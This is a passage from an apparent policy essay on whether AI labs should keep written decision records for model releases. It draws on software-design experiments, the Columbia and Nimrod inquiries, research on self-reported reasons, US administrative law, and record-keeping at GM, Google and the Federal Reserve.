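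Nogueira and colleagues describe another team's case study of a company that had a better experience with decision records. After the company introduced them, its staff were more satisfied with their documentation and relied less on individual memory. The researchers compared surveys from before and after the change, so some of the improvement may have come from the attention given to documentation.

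In the template experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, Nygard's form beat MADR by about 0.8 to 0.7 out of 1, but the scores mostly reflected the writer's convenience. Half of each score depended on how quickly students finished, how rarely they consulted the instructions and how objective they found the form. Another 35% depended on whether they would recommend it, and the last 15% on whether they could recognise its main parts. Nobody had to use a finished record to answer a question, so the experiment is good evidence about which form people will agree to fill in, but it can't show which one an auditor would rather receive.

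### Writing less

The usual reply is to keep fewer or shorter records. Dutoit, McCall and colleagues note that it is impossible to represent all the reasons for even a small system, so every team has to choose which ones to record.

In *The value of design rationale information* (2013), Falessi, Briand and colleagues describe two experiments with 75 master's students that tested which kinds of information people needed for different activities. An item's value depended on its type, such as an assumption or a related requirement, and on what the reader was trying to do. A record limited to the items that readers needed at least half the time would contain, on average, about half as many items as a full one.

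Halving the work would help a lot, but the saving shrinks when readers have different purposes. Suppose a full record has 16 items, and auditors, investigators and people checking for drift each need half of them. If their needs overlap only by chance, just one item in eight is of no use to anyone, so a record that serves everybody must have 14 items. The overlap may well be larger. In the model A example, the investigator and the person checking for drift both needed to know about the allowance for weak testing, while the auditor needed the number of tasks and attempts.

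Expected use is also a poor guide to what an investigator will need. A lab can learn which items auditors use, because they ask many of the same questions every time, but accidents raise questions that nobody anticipated. After the Hugging Face break-in, it mattered what access the on-call staff had assumed the agents had, which might not have been on a list of commonly used items. A lab that chooses what to leave out is also tempted to omit whatever is embarrassing, so it would be safer for outside assessors to help choose the fields.

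A lab can instead write full records for fewer decisions, but the important ones don't always look important. *Lore* argues that small decisions about how to carry out a design far outnumber large ones, and that their reasons are the ones teams most often lose. A rule requiring records only for releases would have missed the advice of 27 June.

It would make more sense to require a record when somebody overrules a warning, makes an exception to a rule or goes ahead before a check is complete. This requirement would have applied to the GPT-4o release, where the testers had doubts, and to the temporary approvals that Anthropic's former roadmap goal allowed.

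General Motors found another way to reduce the work of keeping records. It wanted a library of past problems that staff could learn from, and first planned to have people write up each case in a structured form. *The General Motors Variation-Reduction Adviser* reports that staff had no motivation to write cases for future use, though they were all motivated to talk to colleagues while working on a problem. The company therefore built the system to record those conversations and used better search to make up for the lack of structure. Many staff came to use it every day.

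AI labs already discuss most decisions in writing, in chat channels and comments on documents. Keeping the thread and adding a line on who decided what would take almost no extra work. The thread would be harder to read than a proper record, though, and because it contains only what people said to each other, it may leave out the consideration that mattered most to the person in charge.

### What the cost looks like at an AI lab

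Falessi and colleagues' 2006 experiment gives a rough estimate of the time records take. In a training session, documenting a decision from scratch took an average of 17 minutes, and updating the document after a change in requirements took three minutes. If a release involves 300 recorded decisions, in line with Rosenbacke and colleagues' "potentially hundreds", writing them up would take 85 hours, or about two weeks' work for one person. Real decisions at a lab would take longer to document, because the author has to describe disputed evidence and answer objections. At two hours each, the total is 600 hours. That would be a noticeable burden on a small safety team, but the wages would be small compared with the cost of training an advanced model.

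The value of the records depends on how often people use them. In the experiment, having the reasons led students to make 22 more correct decisions out of every 100. If only one record in ten ever has a reader, and that reader benefits as much as the students did, the lab would have to write about 45 records to prevent one mistake. That would take about 13 hours at 17 minutes per record, or about 90 hours at two hours per record. Preventing a mistake in the choice of a database might not be worth 90 hours of work, but preventing one in a decision to continue a test while agents are breaking into an internal server would be well worth it.

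These calculations assume that a student's gain in an 11-minute exercise would carry over to a safety decision, which is doubtful. They still show that the objection is much stronger against recording everything than against recording a few decisions with serious consequences. Records of those decisions can be worth keeping even if they are rarely read, as long as an occasional reader prevents serious harm.

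### Designers are not auditors

The experiments measure how well people understand a design, how quickly and correctly they change it, and how good a new design is. In all of them, the reader was continuing or assessing someone else's technical work and had no reason to distrust the author. None tested whether a reader could find a false reason, notice a missing objection or decide who was responsible for a mistake.

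The researchers in the 2006 experiment supplied the materials, wanted them to be clear and had nothing to hide. A manager writing a record to defend a release has different incentives, because the manager knows an auditor may tell the public that the manager was wrong. The students' results therefore probably overstate how much an auditor would learn from a record of the same length.

Even within software, there are doubts about how far such results apply. In *Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture*, Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues (2010) explain that experimenters prefer closed settings with few variables, while working architects don't see how the findings apply to large systems that last for years. They add that their students don't usually become architects straight after graduating, because the work depends heavily on experience. A student who has spent a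 few hours with an invented hospital system has even less in common with an evaluator who has spent years testing AI models than with a working architect.

Part of the evidence applies reasonably well to AI labs. Like the students in 2006, reviewers at a lab will often be reconsidering decisions after the people who made them have left and conditions have changed.

The claim that nobody reads the records also applies less to AI labs than to software projects. A software project may have dozens of records and no one whose job is to study them. Anthropic publishes only a few Risk Reports a year, and METR, bloggers and journalists all read them. Internal notes about smaller decisions have no such audience, so they are more likely to go unread until something goes wrong.

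Software may be able to check some records that no person would open. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* examines whether AI models can find places where a project's code breaks its own recorded decisions. A model that did this reliably could go through thousands of records, but the records would still have to exist and be specific enough for the model to check.

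A fairly simple experiment could test whether recorded reasons help auditors. Researchers would plant known faults in a set of past or realistic release decisions, such as an assumption that the evidence contradicts or a warning that nobody answered. They would randomly assign experienced evaluators to receive either the results and logs alone or both plus a decision record. They would then count the faults each group found, the false alarms it raised and the hours it spent, and check whether the evaluators opened the record. In some cases, the record's author should be rewarded for getting the release approved, because none of the design experiments included that incentive.

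The experiment would need about 57 independent judgements in each group if the record raised the rate of finding a fault from 64% to 86%, as it raised correct choices in the student experiment. If the rate rose only to 74%, each group would need about 330. Both figures are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few people are qualified to make these judgements, so each would have to judge several cases, and judgements by the same person are not fully independent.

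Embedded assessors could start with a method that takes less work, similar to Karsenty's. They would write down their questions about a release before opening any decision record. Afterwards they would mark which questions the record answered, which they settled from logs or interviews, and which they never settled.

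## The objection that written reasons may not be the real ones

The reasons written in an AI lab's decision record may not be the real ones. The hypothetical record for model A, for example, explained the 20% limit as an allowance for weak testing. The head of safety may have sincerely believed this, even though the release date actually determined the limit. Or the lab may have picked 20% because model A was likely to pass, and worked out the five points afterwards. Somebody may also have copied the sentence from the previous model's file because the form had a box for assumptions.

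The document would look the same in all three cases. It could even do harm, since people who see written reasons for a decision may stop asking whether those reasons are any good. Two disasters show how serious this can be, because in both the argument for continuing was on file before anyone died.

### Columbia: a rationale that a manager called "lousy"

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth with a crew of seven (PBS, 2003). During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and broken through the heat protection on the left wing, according to the official summary carried by Spaceflight Now. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris like this, but it had done so since the first shuttle flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reproduces the slides that managers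 relied on when they decided to keep flying.

The decision followed a flight in October 2002, when a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off a foam ramp near the front of the tank. NASA's photo analysts wanted to class this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have obliged the agency to solve the problem, or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. NASA had classed every earlier loss from the ramp that it knew about this way. This time managers only asked the tank project to find the cause, with a deadline after the next launch. The deadline later slipped past Columbia's flight as well.

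At a review on 31 October, the tank project's manager presented a "rationale for flight". Its main points were:

- The design of the ramp and the way workers made it had not changed for dozens of flights.
- Foam had not caused dangerous damage in 112 flights.
- Experienced workers had applied the foam by validated methods.
- Foam was no more and no less likely to come off than before.

The conclusion was that the tank was safe to fly with no added risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the first point was false because the ramp's design had changed. The workers' experience didn't make another loss less likely, and the last point could equally have meant that the danger was as high as ever.

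NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. It counted only the 61 flights since the previous loss it knew of, and treated the left and right ramps as equally risky, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. The 99% presumably came from one loss in 122 chances (two ramps on each of 61 flights), which is 0.8%. The board looked at the 72 flights with good enough pictures of the left ramp and found seven losses, or about 10%.

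People at the review objected to the tank project's wording, which described foam loss as never having been a "safety of flight" issue. They insisted on calling it an "accepted risk", which at NASA meant a threat that was known and understood. They then accepted the rationale, although the agency did not understand why the foam came off.

Columbia was already in orbit when Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked for another look at the rationale for flying despite foam loss. On 21 January she told a meeting that she hoped it had been good. After reading the slides, she emailed the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore: "Rationale was lousy then and still is". Both had attended the October review, and neither had questioned the slides. The board concluded that Ham was mainly worried about the next mission, which NASA might have to delay if the rationale proved unsound.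 She had said at the meeting that nobody could do much about damage during the flight. NASA managers declined to request pictures of the wing.

The written rationale failed to prevent the accident and probably made it more likely. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had a strong incentive to judge the new strike the same way because of an argument they had accepted one mission earlier. Calling the strike dangerous would have meant contradicting a formal review in which many of them had taken part. Yet the foam that hit Columbia had about five times the volume of the October piece, and it hit a wing instead of a booster rocket.

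It is harder to tell whether the slides gave the managers' real reasons. The next flight had to collect the crew of the International Space Station before they exceeded the 180-day limit in orbit, and NASA was determined to launch a new part of the station by 19 February 2004. Neither fact was on the slides. The board had access to emails and interviews, but said only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the decision.

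The investigators could show that the reasoning was bad without settling the question of motive. They could check the claim about the design against the history of the tank, and the 99% figure against the photographs. If the file had contained only the words "cleared to fly", they would have had much less to check. Ham's email added evidence that a senior manager could see the weakness when she reread the slides. It is weaker evidence that she saw the weakness in October, because she wrote the email after the foam had hit the wing.

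A lab might justify a release by saying that earlier models caused no serious harm, that it trained the new one in much the same way, and that experienced people tested it. Even if each statement were true and sincere, the argument would still have most of the faults of NASA's slides.

### Nimrod: a safety case that began with its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he attributed the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe.

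The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had compiled the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* contains the review's executive summary, which blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards it had listed "open" and 30% "unclassified". One of these was H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the ministry's team the misleading impression that it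 had finished the work.

Two other organisations could have caught this. One was QinetiQ, a defence technology company that was supposed to provide independent advice. One of its staff signed off BAE Systems reports, or approved their signing, without reading them, according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*. The other was the ministry, which had "outsourced its thinking", according to the review, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

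BAE Systems replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). But the safety case would have been just as poor if something else had started the fire.

Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. His review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concludes that skill and care would have revealed the fire risks, which somebody would then have dealt with. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* is harsher about the method itself, citing Nimrod in its criticism of a "paperwork culture" in which people spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

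That seems to put too much blame on the document, since the hazard had existed for decades before anyone began to write it. The best chance to find the danger was missed in the safety case, which then reassured people who might otherwise have kept looking. The document was more useful to the inquiry, because investigators could compare the list of unfinished hazards, which included H73, with what BAE Systems had told its customer. A bare certificate would have shown only that somebody had approved the aircraft. Investigators still needed evidence about the meetings to show that the company had misled anyone.

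In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) warned of "paper safety". He said many safety cases were too long, written by outsiders for the sake of compliance, and designed to argue that a system was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. He wanted to call them "risk cases" so that authors would start from the dangers. In December, Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review* that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The ministry's current manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls of safety cases.

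Wilkinson also defended safety cases, in a reply to a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson, arguing that they make companies take much more responsibility for their own risks and that regulators could never have written detailed rules fast enough to keep up with new technology. The second argument applies strongly to AI. But *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) observes that supporters have relied on theory and on plausible, common-sense arguments, which are a poor substitute for evidence that the method works.

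Staff who write a safety case at Google DeepMind know from the start what they are supposed to conclude, as BAE Systems' staff did. A second team with the same access could write the strongest case against release. The governance body would then have two arguments to compare, and an investigator could later check whether it had answered the one it rejected.

### How well people know their own reasons

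Neither accident shows whether an honest person can write down the true reasons for a decision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't. In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

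Nisbett and Wilson argued that people don't observe the causes of their choices, so they work out what would be a sensible reason and report that. People choosing stockings would therefore cite quality rather than position, since position isn't a sensible reason to choose a pair.

An experiment that Nisbett published with Nancy Bellows in the same year tested something closer to a safety decision. Students read a file on a woman applying for a job and judged her on several qualities. The researchers varied the file, so that only some students read, for example, that she had good academic results or had spilled coffee during the interview. They then compared the actual effect of each fact on the judgements with the effect the students thought it had. For most of the judgements, the students' reports were no more accurate than the guesses of people who hadn't seen the file. The exception was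 intelligence, where the reports were accurate.

The exception matters for AI labs. Most people share a clear rule that good academic results suggest intelligence, so they know roughly how they judged someone to be intelligent. A lab that releases a model because its score was under the limit also applies a clear rule, so its account of the decision is probably right. The account is less reliable when somebody has to decide whether a few testers' unease outweighs good results, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Later readers also most want the reasons for decisions like that.

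These experiments have limits. The effect of position shows up only in the pattern across 52 people, which a shopper can't see from one choice, so the denials are unsurprising. The choice was also trivial and quick. A safety decision may take weeks of argument, much of it in writing, so the people who make it have more to report than a shopper does.

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report quite accurately what they are attending to while they work on a problem. They are much less reliable when asked afterwards why they did something, because they then have to infer the answer. This supports taking notes during the discussion, including on options considered briefly and dropped, rather than asking the person in charge to write a tidy explanation at the end.

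A written reason can also be useful even if it wasn't the real cause of the decision. In the model A example, anyone could check whether the lab kept the head of safety's promise to reopen the decision after the later test. If it did, it hardly matters whether the five-point allowance or the release date was the main reason for the decision.

### When having to explain improves the thinking

People who expect to explain a decision may think harder about it, or they may only prepare a better defence. In their 1999 review of experiments on this, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that both happen, depending on the circumstances.

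When people learn that they will have to explain a decision can affect how they reach it. In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a criminal case, with the facts pointing to guilt either first or last. Those who didn't expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first, and so did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Those who knew from the beginning didn't give the earlier evidence too much weight.

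In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their views on controversial political questions. Some of them expected to justify these views to another person. Those who knew that person's politics shifted their own views toward that person's, while those who had no such information thought about the questions in a more complex way and considered more objections. But people who had committed to a position before writing down their thoughts mostly defended it.

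Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience with certain qualities.

| What helps | What it might mean at an AI lab |
|---|---|
| The audience's views are unknown | Evaluators write their assessment before they hear whether management wants to release |
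| The audience wants accuracy | The reader gains nothing from a release or a delay |
| The audience cares about how people decided, more than about the result | A reviewer examines good outcomes as well as bad ones |
| The audience is reasonably well informed | An outside evaluator reads the record, not only a lawyer |
| The audience has a legitimate reason to ask | The lab's own policy gives the reviewer this job |

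Staff at a lab with an announced release date know what their managers hope to hear, so the first condition is the hardest to meet. An embedded assessor comes closer to the ideal audience. But most participants in these experiments were students who had little at stake and made their judgements in minutes, so the experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size in a company.

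They do cast doubt on the habit, apparently common among software teams, of recording reasons only after accepting a decision. Reasons written then are likely to be a defence of the decision, though the defence may be accurate.

The form people fill in matters too. Christopher Agoglia, Thomas Kida and Dennis Hanno tested this with practising auditors in *The Effects of Alternative Justification Memos on the Judgments of Audit Reviewees and Reviewers* (2003). The auditors assessed a client's control environment, meaning how seriously its managers took honest accounts and proper checks, and then justified the assessment in one of three kinds of memo. The first listed the evidence supporting the conclusion, the second listed evidence on both sides, and the third addressed each part of the control environment separately. More senior auditors then reviewed the memos.

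The format affected the first group's assessments and the evidence they wrote down. It also affected the judgements of the reviewers, who relied on the memos to understand the client. A lab therefore can't assume that its template only records reasons its staff already have. If the heading is "justification for release", staff may give a reviewer a one-sided selection of reasons without meaning to mislead. In the model A record, a separate heading for each weakness of the test would have made it harder to cover the five-point allowance in one reassuring sentence.

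Safety researchers could repeat this experiment quite easily by giving evaluators the same test results with a different form and seeing whether their recommendations changed.

### Holding deciders to the reasons they gave

American courts have long dealt with officials who think of better reasons after they have made a decision. When somebody challenges a federal agency's decision, the court generally judges it on the reasons the agency gave at the time, not on new ones its lawyers offer later.

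The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *SEC v. Chenery Corporation*. Some managers of a company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them exchange these for shares in the new company. The commission based its order on earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings didn't support the order, and refused to uphold it on grounds the commission could have relied on but hadn't. The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

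Under the rule, an agency can still get what it wants, but it has to decide again, openly, on the new reasons. A lab could do the same by treating any new justification for an old decision as a new decision, with its own date and its own chance for people to object.

*Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) concerned a government agency's decision to drop a planned requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had learned that manufacturers would nearly always choose belts, most of which drivers could easily detach. That was a reason to doubt the belts, but the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The Court refused to accept explanations that lawyers supplied during the case. A decision record with a field for rejected options would have exposed the missing explanation before anyone went to court.

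The most relevant case on insincere reasons is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and wrote in a memo at the time that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The Supreme Court accepted that the evidence could have supported such a decision. But emails and other papers showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court found, by five votes to four, that the stated reason was "contrived" and sent the decision back to his department. The government then dropped the question.

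Ross's memo was written at the time of the decision and gave an adequate reason. On its own, it would probably have survived judicial review. Documents that nobody had written as an explanation exposed the reason as a pretext, and the challengers got many of them only because a court ordered the government to hand them over. Judges rarely allow this, because they normally presume that officials mean what they write and look beyond the official record only when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

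No court applies these rules to an AI lab's decision to release a model. A board or an embedded assessor could apply them informally by disregarding reasons that don't appear in a dated record. This would discourage companies from compiling their account only when a regulator asks, which the EU code allows. But people who know that a reader will hold them to their written reasons tend to include every reason they can think of, and the result may be as long and unreadable as the safety cases Haddon-Cave complained about. A two-page limit, with the deciding reason first, would help.

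Recording objections separately, as the FDA does, gives some protection against a contrived account, provided the objectors write their own. If NASA had asked everyone at the October review to write two lines on the rationale before discussing it, Ham and Dittemore would have had to praise it, criticise it or admit that they had no view. Investigators would have learned more from any of these responses than they did from Ham's January email.

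### Reasons drafted by AI

Until recently, a clear and detailed explanation was at least a sign that somebody had spent time on it. AI tools can now write one in seconds for almost any decision, good or bad.

Software architects already use them this way. Van Heesch and colleagues held a discussion with 22 practitioners and academics at a conference in Germany in July 2026, and found that documenting decisions was among the least controversial uses of AI. The group was also clear that people should make the decisions and answer for them. One participant said, "It should never be 'the AI did it'." Another described a document of basic rules that only humans at the company may edit, because both the staff and the AI tools have to follow it.

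Participants also worried about "cognitive debt", the gradual loss of understanding when people accept AI's work without thinking it through. The researchers suggest that one cause is "fly-by approval", in which a person who gets constant requests for confirmation agrees to them all, as people do with cookie banners. This would be the QinetiQ problem on a larger scale, because people would be signing reasons that no human had considered. The worry is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far. The session lasted 90 minutes, the participants all came from one conference, and nobody compared AI-drafted records with records written by people.

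Barrett and colleagues propose that the person deciding should have to show an understanding of the reasons as well as sign them. Their method has two documents. Experts write the first, the Understanding Basis, which starts from a safety case and adds four checks:

- whether the argument holds together and survives attempts to defeat it
- whether evidence supports its claims
- whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth for this decision, such as treating 200 test tasks as a fair sample of an ability
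- whether it agrees with what people know from other fields, and explains any surprising differences.

In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, the decider claims that "my understanding is sufficient to make decision D". To support this claim, the decider has to be able to follow and explain the reasoning, predict how it would change if the facts changed, and challenge and revise it. The statement also contains the register of what the decider doesn't understand and a note of any unease about the argument, which should prompt a search for facts that somebody has played down.

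Some of the suggested tests would be hard to pass for a decider relying on a text they didn't write. In one, the decider must defend the case without help from AI. In another, they must deal with an AI-written argument that sounds plausible but contains a logical flaw. A chief executive who had skimmed a polished summary would probably struggle with both.

Over 12 weeks, a team of four tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They couldn't make a good case for deploying the agent, so they changed the decision to whether the company should first invest in better controls and more evidence. Writing the personal statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the argument themselves.

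But the team designed the tests of understanding and never ran them. Nobody knows whether real executives would have time to take them, or whether those who pass make better decisions. One author had devised the approach, there was no comparison group, and nobody in the exercise stood to lose money from a delay.

The method also addresses ignorance more than insincerity. Ross presumably understood his voting-rights argument well. An executive could pass every test on a safety case and still release the model because a competitor was about to launch its own.

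A check that takes less work would suit records that AI has helped to write. The reviewer gives the same tool the same evidence and asks it to justify the opposite decision. If the two drafts are equally convincing, the reviewer can't tell from the written justification why the lab decided as it did, and should turn to the evidence and the people involved. The lab could also keep the instructions that staff gave the tool. An instruction to "summarise the arguments on both sides", dated a week before the decision, would be more reassuring than one to "write a justification for releasing model A", dated the day after.

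## The objection that recording reasons discourages candour

Asking everyone at a meeting to write down their doubts works only if they are willing to write what they think. Company lawyers have a reason to discourage such candour, because in an American lawsuit each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents. A note such as "I think this test is too weak" may reach a jury years later. Staff who know this may keep their doubts out of the record, or stop raising them at all.

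If people stop writing down their doubts but still voice them, investigators lose information, though the decision may be as good as before. The decision also gets worse if people stop voicing their doubts.

A frank document can be expensive for a company, as General Motors (GM) found. In 1973 a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, estimated what deaths from fuel fires in crashes cost the company. He assumed up to 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, divided the total by 41 million vehicles on the road, and got about $2.40 per vehicle. In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used his memo against GM. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge cut to about $1.2 billion.

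In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi used nearly 500 mock jurors to test whether juries generally react this way. The jurors tended to punish a carmaker more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. This is awkward for anyone who wants AI labs to record their reasons, because Anthropic's written "risk-benefit determination" is a similar analysis.

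### General Motors and the ignition switch

The Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and could disable the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, about a decade after complaints started. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15 deaths, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

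GM's board hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. Valukas told the Senate that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014).

A missing record badly hindered GM's investigation of the switch. In 2002 an engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch although it fell below GM's standard for turning force. On 26 April 2006 he approved a stronger spring and plunger but kept the old part number. *How one rogue employee can upend a whole company* (Taylor and Ziegler, 2014) reports that no paperwork accompanied the change. GM's investigators therefore believed that every model year had the same switch, and couldn't understand why the crash data looked so different for later cars. In 2009 a safety engineer asked DeGiorgio whether the switch had changed, and he said it hadn't changed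 in any way that would affect the problem.

GM's investigators learned the truth in 2013, when an expert for a family suing the company took switches apart and compared them. GM then took another ten months to issue the recall.

A new part number would have prevented most of this confusion, even with no reasons attached. The episode is also weak evidence that fear of lawsuits makes people record less, because nobody knows why DeGiorgio kept the change quiet. He said he didn't remember making it. Taylor and Ziegler guess that he was protecting himself. That is plausible, but he could have been hiding the mistake from his managers rather than from a court.

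GM's safety meetings provide better evidence. Several employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at critical meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The team found no lawyer who had given this instruction and no document containing it. Staff had passed it on to each other for years, and Valukas's report compares it to an urban myth. For many committee meetings, the team found no clear record of who attended or what they discussed and decided. Many committees had considered the switch, and the team often couldn't identify who had made a decision.

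So staff at an AI lab could stop recording their reasons without being ordered to. A rumour about what the lawyers want may be enough, and a lab that says nothing on the subject makes it easier for one to spread.

GM also discouraged particular words. In December 2005 it sent dealers a bulletin about the switch. A draft had said the cars could "stall", but GM's product investigators removed the word, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). The manager who wrote the draft explained that "stall" was a "hot" word because it could suggest the cars needed a recall. Others at GM confirmed that it might attract the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

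By 2008 the company was teaching this approach. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement with GM, reproduces slides from a training session that January. They told engineers to "write smart" and listed words to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety" and "problem", as well as "rolling sarcophagus". The slides suggested replacements:

| Instead of | Write |
|---|---|
| Defect | Does not perform to design |
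| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10mm |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |

Some of the advice in the slides was good. A measurement is more useful to an engineer than the word "failed", and the slides also told staff to follow up any risk they identified until it was closed. But they gave "This is a safety and security issue" as an example of an unhelpful sentence. Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that engineers need such words to tell their superiors about a suspected problem.

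The training came too late to explain GM's original mistake. In 2004 and 2005, engineers treated the stalling as an inconvenience and rejected fixes as too expensive, because they didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags. Still, avoiding the word "safety" can't have made the mistake easier to correct.

Because there were so few notes of the meetings, Valukas's interviews became the main source for what people had thought, but outsiders couldn't read them. In *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (2015), a federal court in New York held that GM could keep the interview notes confidential, although the company had disclosed the report and agreed to hand over the documents the report cited. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas* (2014) accused the report of omitting evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety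 defect. People suing GM could check the cited documents, but not what the witnesses had said. The public can check even less of WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal, because only a summary is available.

Thin records didn't protect GM from penalties. It paid NHTSA $35 million and promised that its training would expressly disavow wording advice that diluted safety messages. It also forfeited $900 million under an agreement with federal prosecutors. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, 2015), staff had kept an investigation of the airbag failures "offline", outside the normal recall process. The prosecutors gave GM credit for later handing over some confidential legal documents voluntarily. GM might have paid more if its staff had written freely, but they might also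 have found the fault years earlier.

### Google's deleted chats

Google went further than advice on wording in 2008 when, with lawsuits and investigations in mind, it made "off the record" the default for internal chat. Later versions of the system deleted messages after 24 hours if history was switched off. When Google was under a legal duty to preserve evidence, it left employees to decide which chats to save.

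In Epic Games's lawsuit over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in March 2023 that Google had intended to keep chats from being used in the case. He ordered Google to pay the other side's costs of pursuing the missing chats. That December he told the jurors they could infer that those chats would have hurt Google, and they found against the company.

Google also ran training called "Communicate with Care", which warned staff that outsiders might one day read their messages. Employees learned to avoid terms that matter in competition law, such as "market share", and often copied lawyers into emails so that the company could claim the emails were confidential legal advice. In his August 2024 ruling against Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta was taken aback by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no sanction because he had found Google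 liable without needing one. Judge Leonie Brinkema also imposed no sanction in the case over Google's advertising technology in April 2025, for much the same reason, but said its conduct might well deserve one.

These findings support part of the objection, since a major AI developer did respond to legal risk by keeping fewer records. But they concern competition rather than safety, and don't show that Google DeepMind's safety staff behave the same way. Google's lawyers also had a particular reason for caution, because a careless phrase about "market share" can help prove a competition case. It is harder to say which phrases in a safety assessment would do comparable damage, although "we knew about this" surely would.

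### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

The best measurements of how publicity affects discussion come from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Since the 1970s, staff had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members thought the tapes were then erased, and most did not know that staff had kept typed transcripts. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the transcripts existed, and it soon agreed to publish them. It later extended this to new meetings, with a delay of five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

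The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage recorded who disagreed aloud with Greenspan at meetings from 1989 to 1997, where he usually proposed an interest rate and then asked the other members for their views. After 1993 members were less likely to disagree aloud, even allowing for changes in the economy and in the Federal Reserve's forecasts. Their formal votes, which were public throughout, showed no such change. This makes it less likely that members had simply come to agree with Greenspan more often. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) concludes that releasing the transcripts changed members' incentives to dissent.

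Publication also had benefits. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to analyse the same meetings. It separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, from the policy debate that follows. After 1993, the average member used 53% more numbers in the discussion of the economy, or about 11 per meeting instead of 7, and spoke about 9.5% more words. In the policy debate, members spoke at greater length but made fewer separate statements and asked fewer questions, which suggests more prepared speeches and less conversation.

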